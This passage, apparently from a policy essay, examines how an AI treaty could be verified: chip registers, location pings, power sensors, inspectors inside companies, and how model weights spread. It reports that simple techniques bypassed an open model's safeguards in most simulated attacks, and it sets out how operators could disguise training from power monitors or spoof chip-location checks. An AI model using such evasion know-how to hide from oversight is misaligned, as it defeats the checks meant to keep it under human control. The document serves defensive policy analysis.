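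Accounting for chips would start at the factory. Inspectors could fit instruments to the machines to record their output, compare it with the materials the factory bought, and monitor the gates, as American and Soviet inspectors once did at missile plants. They would also check the building against its plans for hidden production rooms. To find undeclared factories, they would need satellites, equipment makers' sales records, and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspicious sites).

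In a data centre, inspectors would pick identifying numbers at random from the declared list and ask the operator to show them those chips. An operator who could not produce a chip might say it had left the day before, so Baker would require data centres to hold every chip for a minimum period before sending it on. Inspectors would also count the chips in the server rooms to look for undeclared ones, and stand at the exits so that nobody could move chips between rooms to avoid the count.

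Random checks take little work. If 1 per cent of a country's declared chips are missing, each chip an inspector picks at random has a 99 per cent chance of being there. The chance that 300 chosen chips are all there is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors who check 300 chips have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. That chance is almost the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million.

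But 1 per cent of 10 million is 100,000 chips, enough for a very large secret project. Inspectors who want to catch smaller thefts have to check more. For a detection probability of *p*, when *M* chips out of *N* are missing, they need about

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M* / *N*)

checks. If a country has declared a million chips and 1,000 are missing, a 95 per cent chance of noticing takes about 3,000 checks. If only 16 are missing, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow in an unmonitored cluster, it takes about 187,000.

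Baker used a similar formula to estimate how many chips inspectors would need to examine. He assumed that a serious violation would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, and that the world had 2.5 billion chips, far more than it had in 2023. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the violation, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. For comparison, he estimated that the IAEA already checked about 25,000 seals and perhaps 140,000 other items a year. The number of visits also looked manageable, since the IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year and the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, many of them without AI chips.

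Inspections also interrupt work. Baker estimated that the interruptions would cost only 0.006 per cent of the world's economic output, even if examining one chip put 100 out of use for a day and AI chips produced all of that output. The comparable figure for nuclear inspections is roughly 0.002 per cent. He calls these figures extremely rough, but they are still good evidence that governments could afford to count chips if they only wanted to catch large violations. MIRI's limit is much stricter, and inspectors could not enforce it by sampling without enormous effort.

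### Chips that nobody declared

Sampling tests whether the chips on a list are in their recorded locations, but inspectors can't sample a chip that was never listed. An operator whose 10,000 declared chips were all present would pass every check, even if it were running another 10,000 in a warehouse across town. Iraq deceived the IAEA in much the same way, by keeping its declared uranium in order while enriching uranium in the buildings next door.

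*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking new chips from the factory onward rather than searching for secret data centres. Very few factories make the chips, but several small data centres can increasingly train one model together, and a search for large buildings might miss them all.

But millions of chips left the factory before anyone kept such a register. Officials would have to work out where they are from old sales records and their owners' declarations. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the compute smuggled into China is larger than the capacity of Colossus 2. A treaty signed now would start with that much uncertainty about China's stock, and those chips would take years to wear out.

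Border guards can use radiation detectors to look for uranium, but not for chips. Smugglers can hide HEU from a detector, but they have to shield it. Nothing distinguishes a switched-off chip from the other electronics in a container, so a customs officer has to open the box or trust the paperwork.

A running chip turns electricity into heat, which can help reveal where it is. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways a country could look for data centres in another country without that country's permission. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Analysts can look for unexplained demand on the electricity grid, surges in chip imports and unusual payments. People who work at a secret site may also report it.

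Satellite images and electricity records work best for detecting very large sites. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to conceal. A thousand draw a little over one megawatt, as many ordinary factories do. Wasil and colleagues expect rough measurements of energy use to reveal only large violations, and they note that a government could disguise a data centre as another kind of plant or split the work between small sites. Inspectors could therefore use satellites and electricity records roughly as the IAEA uses intelligence tips, to decide where to go, but a treaty would still have to grant them access.

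Existing export rules contain the beginnings of a chip register. According to Katten, US-headquartered companies exempted from licences under the American rule of November 2026 have to report every month. If a data centre won't answer questions about its customers, the law presumes that its supplier knows of a forbidden use. A treaty could treat a government's silence in the same way, so that inspectors could accuse it without first having to prove what it was hiding.

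### Asking a chip where it is

Inspectors might not have to visit every site if chips could report their own locations. In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's CSET compared ways to check where an exported chip has gone. They asked whether each method was accurate and secure, and whether an official could verify the result and repeat the check. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only two methods currently meet all four criteria.

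| Method | What an official would learn | Passes all four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | whether the chip is in the building | yes |
| Mail-in inspection | whether the owner can still produce the chip | no |
| Video inspection | what the owner shows on camera | no |
| Inventory software | what the owner's own records list | no |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | the chip's position, if it gets a signal | no |
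| Network topology | which networks the chip connects to | no |
| Timed signals, or "pings" | how far the chip can be from a trusted server | yes |

All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some on accuracy or verifiability as well. GPS also works poorly inside data centres, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

A ping can show that a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server, because no signal travels faster than light. The server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. The chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

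Pings are also cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Washington think tank IAPS, estimated that a system using only software would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling rates, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still want inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

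The method gives only a rough position, and it has other serious limits. It can't locate a chip that is switched off, such as one in a crate, because the chip can't reply. The server also identifies each chip by a secret digital key stored inside it, and someone with the chip in their hands might be able to extract the key and use it to make another machine reply in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by physical quirks of the hardware instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100 per cent of previously measured chips, but only in small tests.

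American officials would mainly use pings to find smugglers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that officials have no reliable way to know where a chip goes after its first export. The proposed Chip Security Act would make exporters add location tracking. By October 2026 a House committee had passed it, and senators had put a version into their annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Feldgoise expects such checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks preventing smuggling completely would be impossible.

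Under a treaty, the same technology would have to do more. Every declared chip might have to respond to pings at regular intervals, and inspectors would visit the site if too many failed to respond. This would save inspectors a great deal of travel. But Huawei and other Chinese makers would have to build the feature into their chips too, and each government would have to trust keys and software from its rival's companies. Like random sampling, pings would also miss any chips that the server doesn't know about.

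### Checking what chips compute

Even a perfect register of chips would not show what the chips are being used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, proposed an early way to check. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records of every training run to show how those weights were produced. An inspector could later collect snapshots from some of the chips and ask the developer to account for them. The inspector could then test whether the records were true by re-running a short part of the training.

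A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, so inspectors would need snapshots from only a small sample of the chips. Shavit also wanted developers to be able to keep their models and data private, and excluded ordinary consumer devices from the proposal. The proposal divided a vague political problem into narrower technical ones, and researchers have been working on similar lists of problems since.

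Much of the later work uses what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre declares everything its chips have done, inspectors check a sample of the declarations, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This becomes much harder as the treaty's limit on training compute gets lower. A site with 20,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days, enough for about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at top speed. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would need to account for a little over a third of the site's work. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, they would need to account for about 99.4 per cent. Inspectors face the same difficulty at large enrichment plants.

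Checking the declarations would normally mean showing a foreign inspector the code, the data and perhaps the model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to confirm a declaration without revealing any of these. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) describes a scheme with two parts. Special-purpose devices in each data centre would record what the chips did, and a separate data centre that both countries had fully inspected would re-run samples of the work. The aim is for inspectors to learn only whether the declaration was correct.

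Both countries would have to trust the verification equipment, but not each other's word. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that a few years of serious effort would probably make this possible. They deliberately used pessimistic assumptions, including that developers would learn to spread training across many sites and that armies and intelligence agencies would be using the chips.

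Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, after interviewing 18 experts. They describe six sources of evidence that could each support a treaty fairly independently. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Governments could start using these human sources with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the technical ones until engineers had made substantial progress on them.

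Security features inside a chip would give the most precise evidence, but they depend on the chip's designer and manufacturer. Devices outside the chip are easier for two rivals to examine together, and technicians could add some to existing data centres.

Power sensors are the simplest of these devices, and researchers tested them several times in 2026. They can detect training because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall regularly. Chips answering customers' questions are not synchronised in this way. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's main supply and wrote software to track the rhythm as it drifted. The software detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators were not hiding, with a false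 alarm rate of 1 per cent.

They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The most successful escaped notice in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale experiments, the disguised training also needed between 93 and 267 per cent more compute to get equally good results. A cheat who needs that many more chips is easier to catch by other means.

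These results come from simulated power readings, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. Researchers have taken real measurements only much closer to the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports readings from a probe clipped round the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. The software used in the study distinguished training from everything else with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

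A sensor can also learn what a site's permitted work looks like and report anything different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this against five disguises and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between permitted tasks, usually within about three seconds. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If 20,000 chips each had such a sensor, that rate would mean more than 2,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at once. The method also depends on the sensor's first recording containing only permitted work. If the operator was already training a model at that point, the sensor could miss hidden training later without any sign that something was wrong.

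Even if engineers solved all these problems, inspectors could use a power sensor to detect only that training was happening, and most treaties would permit some training. They could not use it to determine how capable the model was, or whether a permitted model was developing better algorithms. Training that consists mostly of running the model and rewarding good answers may also produce a weaker regular pattern in power use, because the chips don't need to synchronize constantly.

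In November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers reviewed verification methods in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish methods based on human oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, and say that these vary in maturity and need more research and testing. It is encouraging that researchers from both sides could agree on a list of options, but no finished system was yet available for governments to buy and use to verify a treaty.

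### Inspectors inside the companies

Some people think governments don't need to wait for one. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), an article by Choussat and Khoja, proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres and question the staff. They could also read, but not change, internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. Choussat and Khoja call this whole-lab inspection and credit Dan Hendrycks with suggesting the idea.

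The article appeared a week after more than a thousand employees of top AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Sceptics replied that reliable verification technology was years away. Choussat and Khoja answer that AI companies already keep the necessary records. Most of them log every experiment, and many record what is on their employees' screens to train AI systems. A government could order a company to share these records with inspectors, who could use their own AI systems to read them.

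With that much access, inspectors could enforce rules they could not check with meters. They could see what the biggest computing jobs were for, whether AI systems were doing research unsupervised, and which abilities a developer was trying to improve. This is the proposal's best feature, because even permitted models may be able to do research that the rules ban.

Choussat and Khoja say inspectors could do this without "a single new invention". They are probably right about a company that is cooperating, or one with thousands of employees, which would struggle to keep a secret from a permanent team of inspectors. Scher and Thiergart had also argued that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Their disagreement with Harack and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because most of the unfinished technology is meant to protect secrets. Both governments would need much less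 of it if they were willing to reveal their secrets.

The claim is weaker against a government that has decided to cheat. The logs come from the company's own computers, and an inspector with read-only access sees whatever the company has put there. Nuclear inspectors weigh the cylinders themselves instead of relying on a plant's ledger. An AI inspector would want a comparable measurement, such as a power meter that the company can't tamper with, but researchers are still testing such meters. Interviews help only if someone confesses or is caught lying, and Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well they would work because the people involved in a violation might be able to lie undetected.

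A government could also do the forbidden work elsewhere, with a small and trusted team. Choussat and Khoja rely on accounting for chips to prevent this. Chip makers would hand over their production and sales records, and officials would compare the total with the chips at known projects, then check the result against satellite images and electricity data. They think this would let the United States and China count chips confidently. That may become possible for new chips, but it is hard to reconcile with the current uncertainty about smuggled ones. Read access to companies also gives inspectors no information about a military data centre that no company runs.

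Whole-lab inspection would let each country learn the trade secrets of its rival's companies. Choussat and Khoja accept this drawback but argue that little would change, because staff move between companies, researchers publish, and spies and hackers can steal the rest. They add that a country racing ahead would soon leak its discoveries to its rival anyway.

This is partly true, but a theft gives a rival only fragments, often late, and a company can improve its defences. A permanent inspector would see the whole record as it was written. The country with better methods would also lose more from mutual inspection. The most valuable secrets are ways to train a capable model with less compute. Inspectors who passed these to their own government would make it easier for that government to run a hidden project on a small stock of undeclared chips, the violation that inspections inside companies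 are least able to catch.

American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases, but the hosts kept the warheads covered. Choussat and Khoja compare the AI inspectors they describe to them, but reading an AI company's code and messages is closer to reading a warhead's blueprints, which neither side ever allowed.

Neither country yet gives this much access even to its own inspectors. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that an independent evaluator work inside each American lab with an employee's access to training, but US rules don't require it. Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role during development. Baker's review found that all the strongest nuclear inspection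 systems grew out of weaker ones, so a domestic scheme like Amodei's would be a sensible start.

Governments have rejected a treaty over inspections less intrusive than those Choussat and Khoja propose. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*. The article suggests a more modest bargain for AI, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping progress. Inspectors could verify those declarations with far less access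 than they would need to verify a halt. The article also warns that a country would have little reason to agree if it expected its lead to last.

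## What spreads without the hardware: model weights and know-how

Inspectors could account for every chip in a data centre and still miss an employee who left with a copy of a model. That copy would contain the result of months of computation, whereas a bomb design is of little use without HEU or plutonium. Even supporters of the nuclear comparison treat this as a serious difference.

### Why designs have not been enough

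Design stopped being the main obstacle to building a simple nuclear weapon long ago. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They had a plausible design in about three years. Libya later bought plans for a Chinese bomb from Khan's network, but it could not build the bomb without a working enrichment plant.

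Sastry and colleagues cite two works from 2014 for the claim that weapons information is often not enough, but neither clearly supports it. The first is Kemp's study of centrifuges. Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired them with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). If so, hands-on skill is a fairly low barrier to enrichment, although a state still has to build the plant and run it for long enough.

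The second, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists. She found that programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their governments wanted, however much they spent. Much of what the scientists knew was tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down, so a programme also needed an organisation in which specialists could pass it on. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. According to George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley thinks policy experts misjudge biological weapons because they borrow the nuclear framework, in which the main difficulty is getting scarce materials.

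A published bomb design is therefore fairly harmless because its readers lack the material, and a published recipe for a biological weapon is less dangerous than it looks because they lack the skill. A copied AI model avoids both obstacles, at least for work done on a computer. Training a leading model takes a great deal of tacit skill, as DeepSeek discovered when it couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's chips. But the copied file contains the product of both that skill and the computation, so someone who has a model that can break into computers doesn't need to know how to train one, or even much about breaking into computers.

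Laboratory work is different because the model can only advise, and someone still has to do the work. Ouagrham-Gormley's obstacle remains, though it is probably lower, because a model, unlike a printed recipe, can answer questions about an experiment that went wrong.

### How a model gets out

The simplest way for model weights to spread is for the developer to publish them. Anyone can then download, run and modify the "open-weight" model. This benefits companies and researchers, who can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and be sure that nobody will change or withdraw it. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer permanently gives up the ability to watch for misuse, block users or recall the model. Users can also remove safeguards trained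 into it.

Some developers take precautions. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The controls still don't seem to have been strong. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but government testers have found much the same with other Chinese open-weight models.

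Theft is the second way weights can spread. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, a file of that size would fit on a portable drive, and an ordinary gigabit connection could move it in a little over six hours. The company would still have the original, so no check like the material balance used to account for uranium could reveal the theft.

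The third way is distillation. A developer sends another company's model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, so it never needs the original file. To the other company, the questions may look like ordinary customer use spread over many accounts.

The quality of distilled copies is disputed. A White House memorandum of April 2026 accused foreign companies of secretly distilling American models and said the copies match the originals only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, responds that this was true a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently, and cites GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample. Results for Kimi K3 fit the memorandum better. On 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in a browser's code, it never gained full control of the target, while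 the best closed models did so on an average of 20, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap, which is plausible because a company that blocks questions about hacking gives a distiller few answers to copy.

Distillation still needs chips for training, though perhaps not many. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and makes a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and GPT-5 scores 150. Better algorithms probably account for part of the elevenfold difference in compute, and nobody outside the companies can say how much distillation contributed.

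### How far behind the open models are

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well on a single index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

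Epoch AI made the same kind of comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. Because test scores are uncertain, it counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. The average had been three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months. It used nine sets of tests, two of them not public, and chose them all before it saw any results. On the tests DeepSeek itself reported, the model was only about two months behind.

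UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 did as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on long simulated attacks as one released nearly seven months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) put GLM-5.3 slightly further behind.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Abilities | Lag |
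|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | best available each day, January to May 2026 | general | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lower estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability are probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and that companies with closed models sometimes don't release their best ones. Six months is a reasonable guess for the lag in the abilities that worry governments.

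These lags show how briefly a lead lasts under today's rules. If a company trained a dangerous model under licence, with every chip accounted for, the public might have something similar about half a year later. The lags don't rule out effective chip controls, because open-weight developers need chips to train their models, and a treaty that capped training would slow them too.

### What a copy needs to run

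Supporters of hardware controls can fairly reply that a copied model does nothing until someone runs it, which takes chips. Letting it reason for longer or running more copies takes more chips. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, twice as many chips as MIRI's draft treaty would allow in an unmonitored cluster. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese article, calls running Kimi K3 locally unrealistic.

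The limit applies to anyone who wants to run a very large number of AI agents, copies that carry out long tasks on their own. UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, allowed each model 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. A million agents that each used that much in a day would need 100 trillion tokens. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day in total. The million agents would cost about $17 billion a year at the estimated price of GLM-5.2, $46 a run, or about $430 million with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $1.19 a run.

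A criminal group could hardly pay for that or hide it, but a rich state that already had the chips could do both. Suppose a stolen model needed 40 H100s to serve 100 agents at once. Huawei's Horinger site, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could then run about 200,000 agents, and five sites of that size could run about a million. Hardware would still limit what a thief could do with a copy, but the limit would depend on how many chips the thief already had. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which makes it harder for a newcomer to rent enough chips quickly.

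Hardware hardly limits a single harmful act. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Even at $85 each, the cost of a run with Claude Opus, ten attempts would come to $850. The simulation was easier than a real attack, since the network had a deliberate way in, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a more realistic test, in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. The chips for work on this scale are easy to rent and hard to notice among those rented by other customers. Renting may soon be unnecessary, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before.

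A treaty on chips could therefore do a lot to hinder a secret project that needed millions of AI researchers, but very little to stop one attacker with a downloaded model.

### What a chip treaty would have to add

A treaty would first have to make companies secure their model weights, because if approved companies trained powerful models but guarded the files poorly, a thief could get a powerful model without having to train one. Companies would have to restrict access to the weights and monitor how much data left the building. Brundage wanted inspectors to check for memory sticks. But inspectors who can read a company's files could also leak the weights, so a treaty would have to deny them access to the weights even if it let them see nearly everything else.

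The treaty would also need rules that apply before a model is released, because nobody can undo a release. Testers would have to judge the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. The rules could also require a delay so that defenders can use the model first. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview, giving it to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Hardware controls would help because only developers with many chips can train a model close to the leading ones, which would leave officials with few companies to supervise.

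Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American rules on releasing weights would achieve little alone, and they would meet resistance at home. When the White House threatened action over Chinese distillation in July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models, according to @IT. Open models are also useful for defense. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, came under attack, it used one of Z.ai's open models because the closed models refused to help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of leading models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far.

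Nuclear secrecy rules are a partial precedent for how a government could control model weights. Since 1946, American law has made information about designing nuclear weapons or producing fissile material secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 2001 the US government applied this rule to the laser enrichment method that a private Australian company had developed. Keeping laser enrichment secret did little economic harm, however. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* points out that enrichment typically makes up no more than 5 per cent of the cost of electricity, so consumers had little to gain from a better method. Businesses that already depend on open models would lose much more if model weights were secret.

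These secrecy laws are national, and the IAEA doesn't enforce them. They also tend to lose force once information is public. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, and gave up after a newspaper printed similar information. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls on technology exempt whatever is already in the public domain. The Biden administration, perhaps unintentionally, copied this exemption in its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights.

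In the nuclear case, governments can tolerate that exemption because they never relied on secrecy alone. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to test a copy, largely because it had to build the reactors and make the plutonium. By contrast, a government that stole a model's weights could run the model the same week.

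## What states would receive in return, and who would act on a violation

Governments that joined an AI treaty would have to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres and give up systems that a rival might build anyway. Few would agree unless they got something in return and had some assurance that others would act against any state that broke the treaty. Diplomats negotiating nuclear controls have worked on both problems since 1946, with mixed results.

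### The American offer of 1946

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report took its name from Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned electricity company in Tennessee. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the technical reasoning. Besides the mines, their international authority would have owned every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium in quantity. National governments could have run small research reactors under licence, using fuel that the authority had mixed with other isotopes to make it hard to use in a bomb. (This works well for uranium, as modern reactor fuel shows, but poorly for plutonium.)

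The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading the authority's plants across many countries. If one government had seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have had plants on theirs, and time to respond before the first bomb was ready. The report set out no punishments and relied on everyone noticing the seizure.

President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to escape. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of the ones it had, but only after the controls were working.

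Five days later, when only the United States had atomic weapons, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban the weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls.

The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. It would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium, and to abandon its bomb project while the United States still had an arsenal. Countries friendly to Washington held a large majority in the UN and could have controlled the new authority. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could not have stopped them from punishing it. Stalin had made the bomb a top priority in August 1945 and might have rejected any terms. A UN commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union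 tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The order of steps would be just as hard to agree on for AI. China would probably want the United States to lift its export controls before Chinese data centres admitted inspectors, while the United States would want inspections first. MIRI's draft treaty handles this better than Baruch did, because both countries would stop large training runs at the same time and both would have a veto. But either could use its veto to block action against itself, which Baruch was trying to prevent.

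### Reactors in exchange for restraint

President Eisenhower proposed something less ambitious in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He offered to help other countries use nuclear technology instead of withholding it. Governments with fissile material would donate some to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency became the IAEA, but governments donated very little, and suppliers mostly dealt directly with each customer.

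Some states used the nuclear supplies they received for other purposes. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, after India promised to use the reactor peacefully. The plutonium in India's 1974 nuclear explosion came from that reactor.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) turned the offer into an exchange. Countries that renounced the bomb kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV and got a promise of disarmament talks in Article VI, which sets no deadline. The countries without weapons had some leverage at first, because members had to decide after 25 years how long to extend the treaty. They gave up that leverage in 1995, when members extended the treaty indefinitely.

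Critics have complained about the unequal terms ever since. Indian officials called the arrangement nuclear apartheid and refused to join. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual conditions, so a country that had stayed outside the treaty and built bombs could buy the reactors and fuel that others had earned by renouncing nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites a count of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, of which the United States and Russia had 90 per cent.

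NPT members meet about every five years to review progress. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) describes four weeks of talks that ended in May without a final document, for the third time in a row. The United States and Iran had argued throughout about Iran's nuclear programme. Diplomats had already removed most of what anyone might object to, including, according to Geo News, a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START and all mention of concern about North Korea's programme. The treaty is still in force, and North Korea is the only member to have announced that it was leaving, so most governments seem to think that an unfair treaty is better than none.

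### The Saudi agreement

The terms of the exchange also depend on the number of sellers. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year agreement under which American companies could build reactors in the kingdom. The United Arab Emirates had signed a similar agreement in 2009 and promised never to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Saudi Arabia made no such promise, according to Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), and it does not have to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Mintz and Sharp write in *Key Questions to Prevent Enrichment and Verify Compliance* (2026) that the agreement lacks a ban on enrichment because the Saudis insisted on leaving it out.

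President Trump says the US-Saudi nuclear agreement does not allow enrichment. But WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* explains that the United States could approve a Saudi enrichment plant later. The administration has also classified two letters that accompany the text. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) cites a report that a joint American and Saudi team would first have to conclude that the plant is needed. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has called the inspection terms satisfactory. In early December a close Senate vote was still pending, and the agreement could take effect in mid-December unless both houses of Congress voted to stop it.

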